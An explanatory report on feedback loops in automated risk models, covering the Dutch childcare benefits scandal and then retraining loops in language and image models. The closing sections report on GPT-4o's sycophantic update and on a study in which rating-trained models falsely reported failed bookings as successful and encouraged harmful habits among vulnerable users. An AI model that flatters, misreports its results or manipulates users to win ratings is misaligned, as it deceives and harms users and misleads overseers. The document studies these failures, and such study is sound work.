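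The model used several dozen features, including income, number of children, hours of childcare and debts from earlier benefits. The selection changed over time. *Indicatoren gebruikt bij het risicoclassificatiemodel voor kinderopvangtoeslag door de jaren heen*, an official list covering 2014 to 2019, includes the number of people registered at the applicant's address in all six years, but the distance to the childcare provider in only four.

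Each month the process went like this:

1. The benefits system drafted a decision on every new application and every change to an existing one.
2. Analysts added data from other sources, and the model gave each draft a risk score between 0 and 1.
3. The analysts removed some cases, such as those the office had recently checked.
4. The highest scores went to officials, in numbers that depended on how many staff were free. The system approved the rest automatically.
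5. An official compared the application with the legal requirements, sometimes asked for documents, and approved, changed or rejected it.
6. The result could become an example for training the next version.

The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. The documents give different figures for how many went to officials. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens puts the number at 100 a month, and the ministry's assessment puts it at about 30. But *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, an official study from 2022, counts about 26,000 checks on childcare applications from 2014 to 2019. That averages more than 350 a month, so the lower figures cannot hold for the whole period.

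One of the features was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". The director of the benefits office told investigators that lacking Dutch nationality raised the score but could not produce a high score on its own. This is how logistic regression normally works. For example, a feature that doubles the odds of an error raises a 5% risk to only 9.5%, but it raises a 67% risk to 80%, the level above which the office in principle checked every application. A feature can therefore determine whether people with several other risk factors are checked, even if it makes no difference to most applicants.

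### What the officials knew

Accounts of the scandal conflict on whether anyone looked at an application before the office withheld payment. According to the official documents, officials examined the applications the model selected, and the model never decided who was entitled to benefit. But the office withheld payment first, so the model could delay a payment without human review, though only an official could refuse one. The state secretary responsible for benefits explains in a letter to parliament of 26 November 2021 that new applicants sometimes waited several months (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2021). Parents who already received benefit kept the old amount while they waited for the increase they had requested.

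The officials did not know an application's score or why the model had selected it, so they could not tell parents what had raised suspicion. The second part of Ministerie van Financiën's *Gegevensbeschermingseffectbeoordeling* nevertheless describes human review as a way to notice and repair unjustified distinctions made by the model. The officials could not do this. They could judge whether a particular application was correct, but they could not see that the model was selecting too many people from one group.

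One advantage of hiding the score was that it could not sway officials. But Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that officials looked at the applicant's nationality during these checks, partly because a foreigner's right to the benefit depends on legal residence. Any prejudice among officials could therefore still have affected the results of the checks, and so the training data. The documents contain no evidence on whether this happened.

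### Where the training examples came from

The ministry's assessment lists five sources of examples:

| Source | Label | How the office decided on the label |
|---|---|---|
| A list begun in May 2013 | Correct or incorrect | Mostly earlier checks of uneven quality, some of unknown origin |
| Applications that officials had checked | Correct or incorrect | The type of benefit and how much the check changed the amount |
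| Intensive supervision teams | Incorrect | The teams' list of people who had deliberately broken the rules |
| A trial of faster approval | Correct | Officials judged the file safe to approve |
| Unchecked applications from 2017 | Correct | The final award barely differed from the provisional one |

The first list made up a substantial part of the training data. When the office built the model, it had too few applications it knew were correct, so it also counted applications as correct if the applicants had not changed their details for a long time.

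In its November letter, the Ministerie van Financiën confirmed that applications selected by the model became examples for its further development, which formed a feedback loop. Officials also assessed some randomly chosen applications, a form of exploration, but the letter does not give their number.

A watch list added more training examples. According to a second letter, dated 8 December 2021 (Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021)), people on this list had every application and change checked for a long time, and the results were used to train the model. Staff had put about half the people in the office's fraud register on the list. The ministry could not work out why they had chosen those people and not the others.

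#### When extra checks raise a group's score

When officials check one group more often, they find more correct applications as well as more incorrect ones. Whether the group then looks worse depends on which results enter the training data.

Suppose that 10% of applications contain an error, both among Dutch citizens and among everyone else. The training set starts with 1,000 unchecked applications that the office assumes are correct, 900 from citizens and 100 from non-citizens. Officials then check 200 applications from each group and find 20 errors in each. If the office adds only the errors, the apparent error rates are:

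- citizens: 20 / 920 = 2.2%
- non-citizens: 20 / 120 = 16.7%

If it uses only the 400 checked applications, both rates are 20 / 200 = 10%. Non-citizens look worse in the first calculation only because officials checked them at a much higher rate.

In the real training data, the supervision teams supplied only incorrect examples, while the ordinary checks supplied both correct and incorrect ones. More checks on a group could therefore have raised or lowered its scores, and the published documents do not give the numbers needed to tell which.

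#### Strict rules in the labels

The labels also depended on how strictly officials applied the law. Until October 2019, officials could treat a whole application as unjustified if a parent had left a small part of their own contribution unpaid, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's December letter. The size of the correction helped determine the label, so a small mistake could go into the training data as a clearly incorrect application.

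Some corrections were wrong. Ministerie van Financiën acknowledges in the November letter that parents could lose benefit if the office failed to record their documents properly. It also writes that the model often gave a small parental contribution a lot of weight, because officials found more errors among parents who paid one. Parents on low incomes generally pay the smallest contributions. A plausible inference is that the model partly learned who was likely to suffer from strict enforcement, and not only who was likely to make a mistake.

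### How often the model changed, and who checked it

Amnesty describes the model as able to change "independently and autonomously". The ministry's letters describe it as constantly developing, with weights that could differ from month to month. The surviving scorecards suggest that it changed less often. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens obtained eight, from March, June, September and December 2016, August 2017, May and October 2018, and April 2019. They are three to nine months apart. There may have been others, and the office kept no documentation of training before March 2016.

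The ministry's assessment supports the view that the model was retrained less frequently. Most monthly runs were supposed to begin with a newly trained model, but this did not happen very often. In March 2021, the latest scorecard was still from 2019.

People were also involved in every update. Enforcement staff and officials proposed features, and data analysts chose the examples, labelled them and ran the training software. The software then set the weights and the cut-offs between ranges. Before a new version's selections took effect, an official was supposed to check a sample, and enforcement analysts could send the model back for changes. However, Ministerie van Financiën reports that staff rarely checked samples because they lacked the time.

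Those checks would in any case have tested whether high-scoring applications contained errors. A version that sent officials a disproportionate number of applications from non-citizens could have passed if enough of the applications it sent contained errors. The November letter acknowledges that evaluations covered the model's technical performance, the handling of cases and the money recovered, but did not adequately cover the model's purpose or its output as a whole. The office did not examine what kind of people received the highest scores until an advisory committee asked in late 2019, and it did not use the model to select applications after that.

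### Citizenship as a risk factor

The office included citizenship in 2013 for two reasons. A criminal gang had recently brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands to claim benefits in their names, and staff had the impression that applicants without Dutch nationality made more mistakes. *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (Tweede Kamer, 2021), a record of written questions from the lower house of parliament and the answers to them, also mentions errors by foreign students applying for rent benefit.

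On the May 2018 scorecard, one value of the citizenship feature was worth 8 points and the other −1. The 8 points presumably went to applicants without Dutch nationality, since lacking it increased the risk score. People whose nationality was missing or unknown also got 8 points. The effect of this nine-point gap depends on the points for all the other features.

Retraining seems to have reduced the weight of citizenship. Ministerie van Financiën explains that the model was trained on more and more correct applications from people without Dutch nationality, perhaps because the office had improved its website and offered help in other languages. By October 2018 the feature no longer helped to predict errors in childcare applications, so the office removed it. It also removed the feature from the rent benefit model after April 2019.

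This suggests that a feedback loop does not always amplify the bias it starts with. A model frozen in 2013 would have kept whatever weight citizenship had then. But a feature can also lose weight because other features now provide the same information. The December letter describes how a new feature in the model could make an older one redundant.

A good candidate for such a replacement is the age of a person's citizen service number, which the model also used. Residents receive this number when they first register. Its age was a strong proxy for being a recent immigrant, and according to the ministry's assessment, the model used it to find out how long someone had been in the Netherlands. The median age of the number was two years among people selected for childcare checks, compared with 28 years among all recipients.

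The people at the top of the ranking hardly changed after the citizenship feature had gone. In *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, two comparisons stand side by side:

| Group | Without Dutch nationality |
|---|---|
| 1,000 highest childcare scores in one month of 2019 | 21.2% |
| All other applicants that month | 4.5% |
| People selected for childcare checks, average over several years | 21% |
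| All childcare benefit recipients, average over several years | 4% |

The first two rows date from after the feature was removed from the childcare model. The long-term figures imply that people without Dutch nationality were about six times as likely as Dutch citizens to be selected. The ratio was also about six for rent benefit, where they made up 31% of those selected and 7% of recipients.

Much of this gap could come from income and family circumstances. The selected childcare applicants earned €14,948 a year on average, compared with €38,485 for all recipients, and 23% had a partner, compared with 86% of all recipients. The ministry points out that people on low incomes receive the largest benefits and so risk the largest repayments. That may explain why the office wanted to check them, but it does not show that they made more mistakes.

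Because the scorecard adds up points, analysts could make a first estimate of how many checks depended on citizenship. For each month's applications, they could subtract the citizenship points, leave everything else alone and count how many people would no longer have been selected. The ministry maintains that it cannot isolate the effect of one feature, because the others would adjust if analysts removed it and retrained the model. That is true of retraining, which this simpler test does not require. The result would be incomplete, since the office could not recover the feature scores for 2014.

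#### The dispute over nationality

The government has stressed that the model used whether someone had Dutch citizenship, not their nationality more broadly. The model did not record which foreign nationality someone had, and a person with both Dutch and Turkish nationality received the same points as someone who was only Dutch. The answers in the Tweede Kamer's record make the same distinction.

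Amnesty International argues that the feature still gave everyone without Dutch nationality a higher risk score. Amnesty calls this racial profiling because the authority assumed that people from certain groups were more likely to break the rules.

The government's description of the feature is accurate, and it weakens the claim that the feature itself sorted people by ethnicity. A Swede received the same points as a Ghanaian, and most Dutch people with foreign parents received none of the extra points. But the description does not rebut the charge of discrimination by nationality. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that the feature treated people differently by nationality without an objective justification, and that the office could have used less intrusive information. The legal test for a foreign applicant is whether they have a right to live in the Netherlands, and the scorecards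 had no feature for that. The state secretary told parliament in November 2020 that she fully agreed that this use of nationality in enforcement was discriminatory.

### Inquiries into whole nationalities

The office also searched for fraud by nationality without using the model. In January 2014 it followed up a tip about false deductions for charitable gifts on the tax returns of 120 to 150 people. All the returns came from one internet address linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam, and investigators suspected that someone was taking advantage of these people. In response, the office listed everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had applied for a benefit since the start of 2013, including 6,047 applicants for childcare benefit.

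The office listed all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants, at least 40 times as many people as the tip concerned, and the regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, could not establish why it had gone so far. An internal review found no clear link between nationality and abuse. The tax authority denies that it investigated the Ghanaian applicants further. The regulator could not confirm this, so it is not known whether the office checked the people it listed.

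In a second case, in February 2014, two citizen service numbers from an old fraud investigation became active again. The office then listed all 363 Bulgarian nationals who had applied for childcare benefit in the previous seven months. It classed 246 of them as risky and decided to summon them by letter to a tax office.

If inquiries like these led officials to examine applications, the results could have entered the model's training data as checked cases. Applicants whom the intensive supervision teams judged to have broken the rules deliberately could have entered it as examples of incorrect applications. No published document shows that this happened to a particular Ghanaian or Bulgarian applicant.

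The 2022 study found that a screening team added the model's risk scores to fraud tips and could pass them to the supervision and fraud teams. A high score might therefore have contributed to an investigation whose result later trained the model. This would be a hidden feedback loop of the kind Sculley and colleagues described. Each step in the loop existed, but there is no record of how many cases went through all of them. The tax authority insists that the scores only supplemented tips and did not determine which organised fraud cases to open.

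### The model and the recovery rules

The model affected who was checked, while the law and the way officials applied it determined what a mistake cost. These effects multiply. Suppose that 30% of parents have made a €200 mistake in a €10,000 claim. Officials check 1% of one group and 6% of another, and always find the mistake. The average loss per parent is then:

| Rule | Group checked at 1% | Group checked at 6% | Difference |
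|---|---|---|---|
| Parents repay only the mistake | €0.60 | €3.60 | €3 |
| Parents lose the whole benefit | €30 | €180 | €150 |

If all groups were checked equally, the all-or-nothing rule would still ruin some families, but it would not single out one group. Unequal checks would still be discriminatory if repayments were proportionate, but families would lose much less money. It makes little sense to divide the damage between the model and the rules, because in this example the all-or-nothing rule makes the gap between the groups 50 times as large.

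Many parents were arguably harmed without the model. The December letter describes other ways applications reached officials, including a separate procedure for very large benefits and investigations of childcare providers that could lead to checks on all their customers. Those investigations did not use the model to choose parents. The same rules then applied to everyone, and the authority often refused an affordable repayment plan to people it accused of intent or gross negligence, sometimes only because they owed more than a certain amount.

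How much the model itself contributed remained unclear years later. The decree *Instellingsbesluit begeleidingscommissie risicoclassificatiemodel toeslagen 2024* (Staatscourant, 2024) set up a committee to oversee a further study of what happened to people after the model selected them.

### Should governments ban self-learning models?

Amnesty International wants the Dutch government to ban public-sector algorithms that keep learning while in use if they make decisions with legal effects, affect people's rights and freedoms, or have a major impact on society. It argues that such systems obstruct accountability because neither the people they affect nor the officials who use them can find out how they calculate a score.

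Because of gaps in the archive, a parent selected in 2014 can no longer learn which features counted against them. The tax authority acknowledged that the model used citizenship before March 2016, but the regulator could not verify this. If the model had stayed fixed, one scorecard would have been enough to answer these questions for every parent.

The main argument against a ban is that fixed models also go wrong. If applicants who once made many mistakes get better help and start making fewer, a model that never retrains will still treat them as risky. If the ministry is right about why citizenship lost its weight in the model, that is an example. A ban would also have to define precisely what it prohibits. The Dutch model changed a few times a year, when analysts gave it new examples and ran the software, and an agency could present the same process as a series of fixed models, each with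 a new version number.

A fixed rule that needs no training data can also disadvantage the same people. Alongside the model, the benefits office held back applications from anyone who had never received a benefit and whose citizen service number was less than a year old, and called these applicants in with their documents. People born in the Netherlands have had a number since childhood, so the rule mainly affected newcomers.

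A larger example is the checks on student grants by DUO, the Dutch student finance agency. From 2012 to 2023, DUO used a risk profile to find students who claimed the higher grant for living away from home while still living with their parents. The profile consisted of fixed rules about type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. It did not include nationality or ethnicity, but it led to more checks on students with a migration background, and in March 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination. A ban on self-learning models would not have prevented this. Amnesty's separate proposal to forbid nationality, ethnicity and their proxies in risk scores for law enforcement might have prevented it, but only if someone had noticed that distance from the parents' address can act as a proxy.

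A less drastic option is to allow retraining but require someone to approve each version, after comparing how often it selects people from different groups for checks and how often those checks find an error. The agency would also have to archive every scorecard and keep checking some applications at random. The 2022 study recommends random samples, control groups and better records. These measures would address most of the failures in the benefits office, but they depend on staff having time for the checks, which they did not have there.

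The ministry moved towards fixed rules. For a trial with 500 rent benefit applications in September 2021, the benefits office wrote new selection criteria, such as a rent that an applicant had changed three times in quick succession. The criteria had no variable weights, and the office did not reuse the old training examples. Officials knew why an application had been selected and told the applicant the reason. According to Ministerie van Financiën, the office no longer used any self-learning models at that time.

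In May 2026 the Dutch State Commission against Discrimination and Racism went further than Amnesty's proposed ban and called on the government to stop data-driven profiling. Such a halt would apply whether or not a model retrains, so it could also cover fixed profiles like DUO's. Agencies would then have to choose people for checks at random, check everyone, or act on evidence about an individual case.

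## Language and image models: learning from users and from their own output

Language and image models learn from sources such as what users type, how users rate the answers, and text and pictures from the internet, some of which earlier models produced. Each source can create a feedback loop. Users whom a model serves badly may leave and stop supplying data, a model's mistakes may return as training examples, and a developer who trains on ratings may reward the model for whatever pleases people.

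Researchers have tested the first two of these loops on racial and gender groups, but almost entirely in experiments. The evidence on ratings comes partly from live products with millions of users. It shows that the loop exists, but it does not compare protected groups.

### When badly served users leave

Developers usually train a model to minimise its average error, so a small group has little influence on the result. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied what happens when members of that group give up on the service. They follow each group separately with a simple retention model:

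next number of users = current number × share who stay + new arrivals

The higher a group's error rate, the smaller the share of its users who stay. Suppose a speech recogniser gains 1,000 users from each of two groups every month, and the share of each group that leaves each month equals its error rate. A group with 10% error settles at 10,000 users, because 1,000 leave and 1,000 arrive each month. A group with 20% error settles at 5,000, so it supplies a third of the data despite making up half of new users. If retraining on these data changes the error rates to 8% and 25%, the groups will settle at 12,500 and 4,000 users, and the second group's share of the data will fall to 24%.

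The groups can become unequal in size even if they start out equal. Suppose a voice assistant must use one speaking speed for everyone. Half of its users want a speed of −1 on some scale, half want +1, and each retraining sets the speed to the average of what current users want. Hashimoto and colleagues analyse a case of this form, in which a user's loss is the squared distance between the speed and their ideal, and the fraction of users who stay is e^(−loss). At a speed of 0, 37% of each group stay, and if 1,000 new users join each group per round, both groups settle at about 1,582 users.

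If one group then happens to have 1,600 users and the other 1,564, the average shifts slightly towards the larger group. More of its members stay, and the gap grows from 36 users to 40. The gap keeps growing by about 10% a round at first, and eventually the speed suits only one group.

The researchers found the same pattern in a simulated classification task with two groups of equal size. A single rule worked well for both groups, so the service could have kept everyone, unlike the one-video platform that Pagan and colleagues simulated. But the best rule for either group alone was right only half the time for the other. Ordinary retraining began with high accuracy for both groups, but in most runs accuracy for one group fell quickly after about 300 rounds.

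#### Training for the worst-off users

Hashimoto and colleagues propose distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst mix of users within a set distance of the current mix. In practice, training ignores everyone whose loss is below a threshold η and minimises the average of (loss − η)² for the rest. Suppose that 90% of users belong to a majority, η is 1, and the developer can choose between two versions:

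| Version | Majority's loss | Minority's loss | Average loss | Average squared excess over 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.30 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.55 | 0.325 |

Ordinary training favors version 1 and robust training favors version 2. Robust training does not require data on who belongs to which group, so services that do not record race or dialect can use it. However, an update gate that compares average loss would still reject version 2, so the operator would have to change the gate too.

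In the simulated classification task, robust training kept accuracy at about 80%. Even for a group that made up only 1% of the data, the model was right about 75% of the time.

#### Autocomplete in two dialects

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the method with people. They built autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets in two dialects, African-American English and Standard American English. An earlier study had estimated which tweets came from African American and white users. The researchers trained an ordinary and a robust version on each of five mixes, with between 10% and 90% of the tweets in African-American English.

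They then assigned each crowd worker to one system and one dialect. Each worker retyped ten tweets with the system's help, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used the 1,000 responses to simulate how the two groups of users would grow or shrink.

For African-American English, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share who would stay from 70% to 85%. Both measures fell slightly for Standard American English. If those retention rates and the number of arrivals stayed fixed, robust training would double the eventual size of the African-American English group, from 3.3 times its arrivals per round (1/0.30) to 6.7 times (1/0.15). The workers' comments suggest they valued help with slang more than help with common words.

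This finding does concern a racial minority, but the experiment observed only part of the loop. The workers copied tweets assigned to them and may not have spoken the dialect. They also only said whether they would stay, which is easier than actually staying or leaving. The later rounds took place only in the simulation, because a full live test would have cost too much.

Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the people for whom the model's loss is highest may not be the ones who have suffered discrimination. It is also vulnerable to bad data, because any nonsense someone feeds the system will have a high loss, and robust training will give it extra weight.

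As in lending, retraining can reach a stable point that is unfair. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that common fairness corrections can reduce the resulting differences in loss between groups, but may also fail and keep the model from stabilizing.

### When model output becomes training data

People who post photographs online may accept the tags a model suggests, and a developer may later train the model's next version on those tagged photographs. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) studied when this makes a bias grow. They found that it depends largely on whether the model's outputs look like random samples from its training data.

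Suppose people have labelled 1,000 images, 60% as A and 40% as B, and nothing in the images shows which label is right. A model that always picks the most likely answer will label every new image A. Adding 1,000 of its labels to the data raises the share of As to 1,600 out of 2,000, or 80%. Another 1,000 raises it to 87%. If the model instead picked A 60% of the time, it would add 600 As and 400 Bs, and the share would stay at 60%.

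Sampling makes the model less accurate, though. A model that always answers A is right 60% of the time, while one that answers A at random 60% of the time is right in only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases. An update gate based on accuracy would therefore select the version that amplifies the bias.

Fresh labels from people limit the damage. Let δ be the amount by which a model exaggerates a bias in its training data, and h the share of new data that people label. Human labels add no extra bias, so in the long run the data settle where

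extra bias in data = (1 − h) × (extra bias in data + δ)

Solving this gives an extra bias of δ(1 − h)/h in the data and δ/h in the model's output. If a model exaggerates by two percentage points, its output is eventually four points off when people label half of the new data, and ten points off when they label a fifth. Without any human labels, the bias has no limit. Taori and Hashimoto prove that δ/h is an upper bound as long as δ does not increase as the dataset grows.

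#### Gender labels, dogs and quotation marks

Taori and Hashimoto tested the theory on imSitu, a set of photographs labelled with the activity and people shown. They chose activities that the data associate with women, such as cooking, where 70% of the labels were female. They started with 50,000 examples and added 5,000 in each round. After 16 rounds, the model labelled 97% of the people as female when it had supplied 80% of the new labels, and 95% when it had supplied half. Labels for activities associated with men also became more male.

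This is direct evidence that a loop can strengthen gender stereotypes. But the first model, which had not yet learned from any of its own labels, already labelled about 90% of the people as female. Ordinary training accounted for about 20 points of the increase and the loop for only five to seven, although the loop could have added at most about 10.

Image models do not always behave this way. In another test, half of the pictures showed dogs, and a model classified new pictures for 90 rounds. The share it classified as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when it supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. The model always picked the most likely label, but a classifier that fits its training data almost exactly can still reproduce the mix of labels in that data. Accuracy improved by about two points because the dataset grew, so a developer would have had good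 reason to keep retraining.

The researchers also retrained GPT-2, an early language model, on its own sentence endings. With beam search, which looks for a highly probable sequence of words, the average number of quotation marks per ending, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 2.5 to 5.7. With nucleus sampling, which draws words at random from the more likely options, it rose from 0.4 to 0.6. Toxic language did not increase with nucleus sampling, and it fell by about three points with beam search because the first model was already less toxic than its training data and the loop widened that difference.

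Training the model far longer than usual, until it closely fitted its training data, reduced the number of quotation marks under beam search to 0.8. However, the endings became less coherent, and the share of them that the model had memorised rose from 11% to 25%. The tests on dogs and GPT-2 show how the loop works but did not examine protected groups.

All these experiments assume that every model output goes back into the training data. In reality, people choose what to post, and someone who notices a wrong tag may correct it. Their choices could reduce the bias or add to it.

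#### Groups that disappear over generations

*Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) studies chains of models in which each new classifier learned from labels produced by the previous one. In some chains, an image generator also learned from its predecessor's pictures. Generators in such chains can undergo model collapse, in which rare kinds of output disappear and the results become more alike.

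The largest effect appeared in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the researchers compared groups by gender. The minority group's share of the generated pictures eventually fell to 0%. In FairFace, a dataset balanced by race and gender, classifiers started with an accuracy of only 57% at predicting gender and lost all ability to predict it within ten generations.

It was hard to predict which group or label would come to dominate. In a set of handwritten digits, the generated images all ended up looking like an 8, or like every digit on top of one another. The researchers had defined digits of 5 and above as the favoured class, so that class dominated only because of the shape the images had converged on. In CelebA, most of the generated pictures fell into the unfavoured class, reversing the original balance.

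An operator who tested each classifier against its predecessor's labels could miss all of this. On that test, the classifiers showed almost 100% accuracy and no unfairness between groups, because each one had learned the errors of the last. An update gate needs some test cases with labels from outside the loop.

Wyllie and colleagues tried two corrections. Mixing in an equal amount of real data greatly slowed the decline. They also drew up to a quarter or a third more samples than they needed, then chose from them to represent every combination of group and label as evenly as possible in each training batch. This generally reduced unfairness between groups, but it did not help the FairFace classifiers because the first generator had produced too few usable faces of people who were not white.

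Conditions in the chains are harsher than in most real systems, because every model in the main experiments was trained only on its predecessors' output. In the CelebA chain of classifiers, accuracy was close to chance from the start because the first generator misrepresented the original photographs. Part of the harm in that chain therefore came from a poor generator rather than from repeated training.

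#### A model trained on its own biographies

The same kind of loop can change how a language model associates gender with work. For *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) began with 27,752 short biographies written by people, divided equally among 28 occupations. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on these. They then had the model write new biographies and trained it on those, repeating the process for five rounds. In one version of the experiment, the model continued the opening words of real biographies. In the other, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples.

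After each round, the researchers gave the model real biographies and asked it to choose between two related occupations, such as nurse and physician. The gender gap in the table is based on the difference between how often it recognised the right occupation for men and for women. The knowledge score is the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a general multiple-choice test:

| Round | Gap, real openings | Knowledge, real openings | Gap, three examples | Knowledge, three examples |
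|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 40.6 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5 | 18.8 | 38.8 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5 | 15.6 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8 | 13.9 | 26.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1 | 13.5 | 24.6 |

With real openings, the gap grew by almost half over the five rounds. Relative to women in the same occupations, the model became worse at recognising male nurses and better at recognising male professors. With three examples, the gap rose and then returned almost to where it began. By then the knowledge score was no better than guessing, and the model was also worse at recognising occupations, so the gap may have narrowed because performance had declined for both men and women.

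Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before the usual signs of collapse appear. The first round supports this, since the gap widened in both versions while the knowledge score barely moved. Later rounds provide weaker evidence, because the knowledge score had already fallen by more than six points by the time of the largest jump, from 15.9 to 20.4. A gate that included the knowledge test would probably have stopped the updates by then.

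Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, fell from 16.1 to 10.6 with real openings. The researchers measured it on each round's training data, which the model itself had mostly written, so the drop shows only that the text had become easier to predict. A developer who watched only perplexity would have seen steady progress without any evidence that the model had become better at predicting what people write.

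The gap also grew when the researchers discarded the retrained model after each round and trained a fresh copy on the new text. With real openings, the gap was 17.9 after five rounds. So starting each update from a fresh copy does not solve the problem if the training text is already biased.

A model's output can also reach later training data through the people who use it. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) reports that participants in hiring experiments who worked with a moderately biased system copied its racial preferences almost exactly. They resisted only when the bias was extreme. The paper argues that their decisions then enter the text and feedback that train the next model, but the experiments did not measure this step.

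### When users' reactions train the next version

Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016, is a famous example of users corrupting a model, but it is unclear how much it learned after deployment. It posted racist and other offensive messages within a day, and Microsoft withdrew it. Zeus News reported that many of the worst messages were copies, because Tay would repeat whatever a user told it to. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability but did not disclose the flaw, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016). Harvard's *Tay* only supposes that users' tweets entered its training data. A chatbot can repeat a sentence without retraining on it, so Tay is weak evidence of a feedback loop.

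#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Better evidence comes from ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, several reward signals score the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Different signals can favour different answers, so the weight given to each signal affects which answers the model learns to give.

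Suppose that a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the totals are:

- frank answer: 0.8 − 0.2w
- flattering answer: 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering answer wins once w is above 40%. Neither signal has changed, and both may still be useful on most questions.

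Something similar seems to have happened in an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers.

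This was an early assessment, and it does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. The update was also not unattended. Staff tested the new version and decided to release it, but their checks missed or underrated the problem:

- **Fixed tests.** The results generally looked good, but no test used in the release decision measured sycophancy.
- **Live test.** The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so this check relied on the same kind of signal that had probably contributed to the problem.
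- **Safety tests.** The ones that could block a release focused mostly on harm by malicious users.
- **Expert testers.** Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the good results from users.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over behaviour problems, even when its metrics look good.

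User return rates, like ratings, can mislead a developer. The Decoder, citing a *New York Times* investigation, reports that daily and weekly return rates had become the main measures of ChatGPT's success. The newspaper identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive was receiving emails about troubling conversations by March 2025, so the April update cannot explain all such conversations.

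#### A model that treats some users differently

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one test, the simulated user could not see that an attempt to book a ticket had failed. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, because reporting the failure brought bad ratings. Average ratings can also hide harm to a small group of users.

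In another test, users asked the model for the kind of advice a therapist gives, and only 2% of them rewarded it for encouraging harmful habits. The background information described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise them and encourage their habits, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. Even if it harmed all of these users, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain only about 20 harmful ones. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

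Adding safety training helped little and sometimes improved test scores without removing the behaviour. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The 2% were vulnerable users, not a protected group, and both the users and their ratings were artificial. Still, the experiment shows that training on ratings can lead a model to treat groups of users differently without being given group labels. The same process could affect people of different ages or nationalities if they differed in both how they rated answers and how they wrote, but Williams and colleagues did not test this.

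#### Coding assistants that update within hours

Some developers now retrain assistants on users' behaviour several times a day. Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab feature predicts and suggests a programmer's next change. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how the company trains Tab on more than 400 million requests a day. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

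They explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make no suggestion when p is below 25%. The resulting version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% larger share of them. For the same number of requests, that is about 1% more accepted suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer interruptions.

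This reward could create the same trap as selective labels in hiring if the model underestimates how often a certain kind of programmer would accept its suggestions. The training method relies on some randomness in the model's behavior, and this exploration may correct such an error, but slowly.

Cursor later extended the approach to Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report that the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours. The system turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it, and releases the new version if there are no significant regressions. In a live comparison, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

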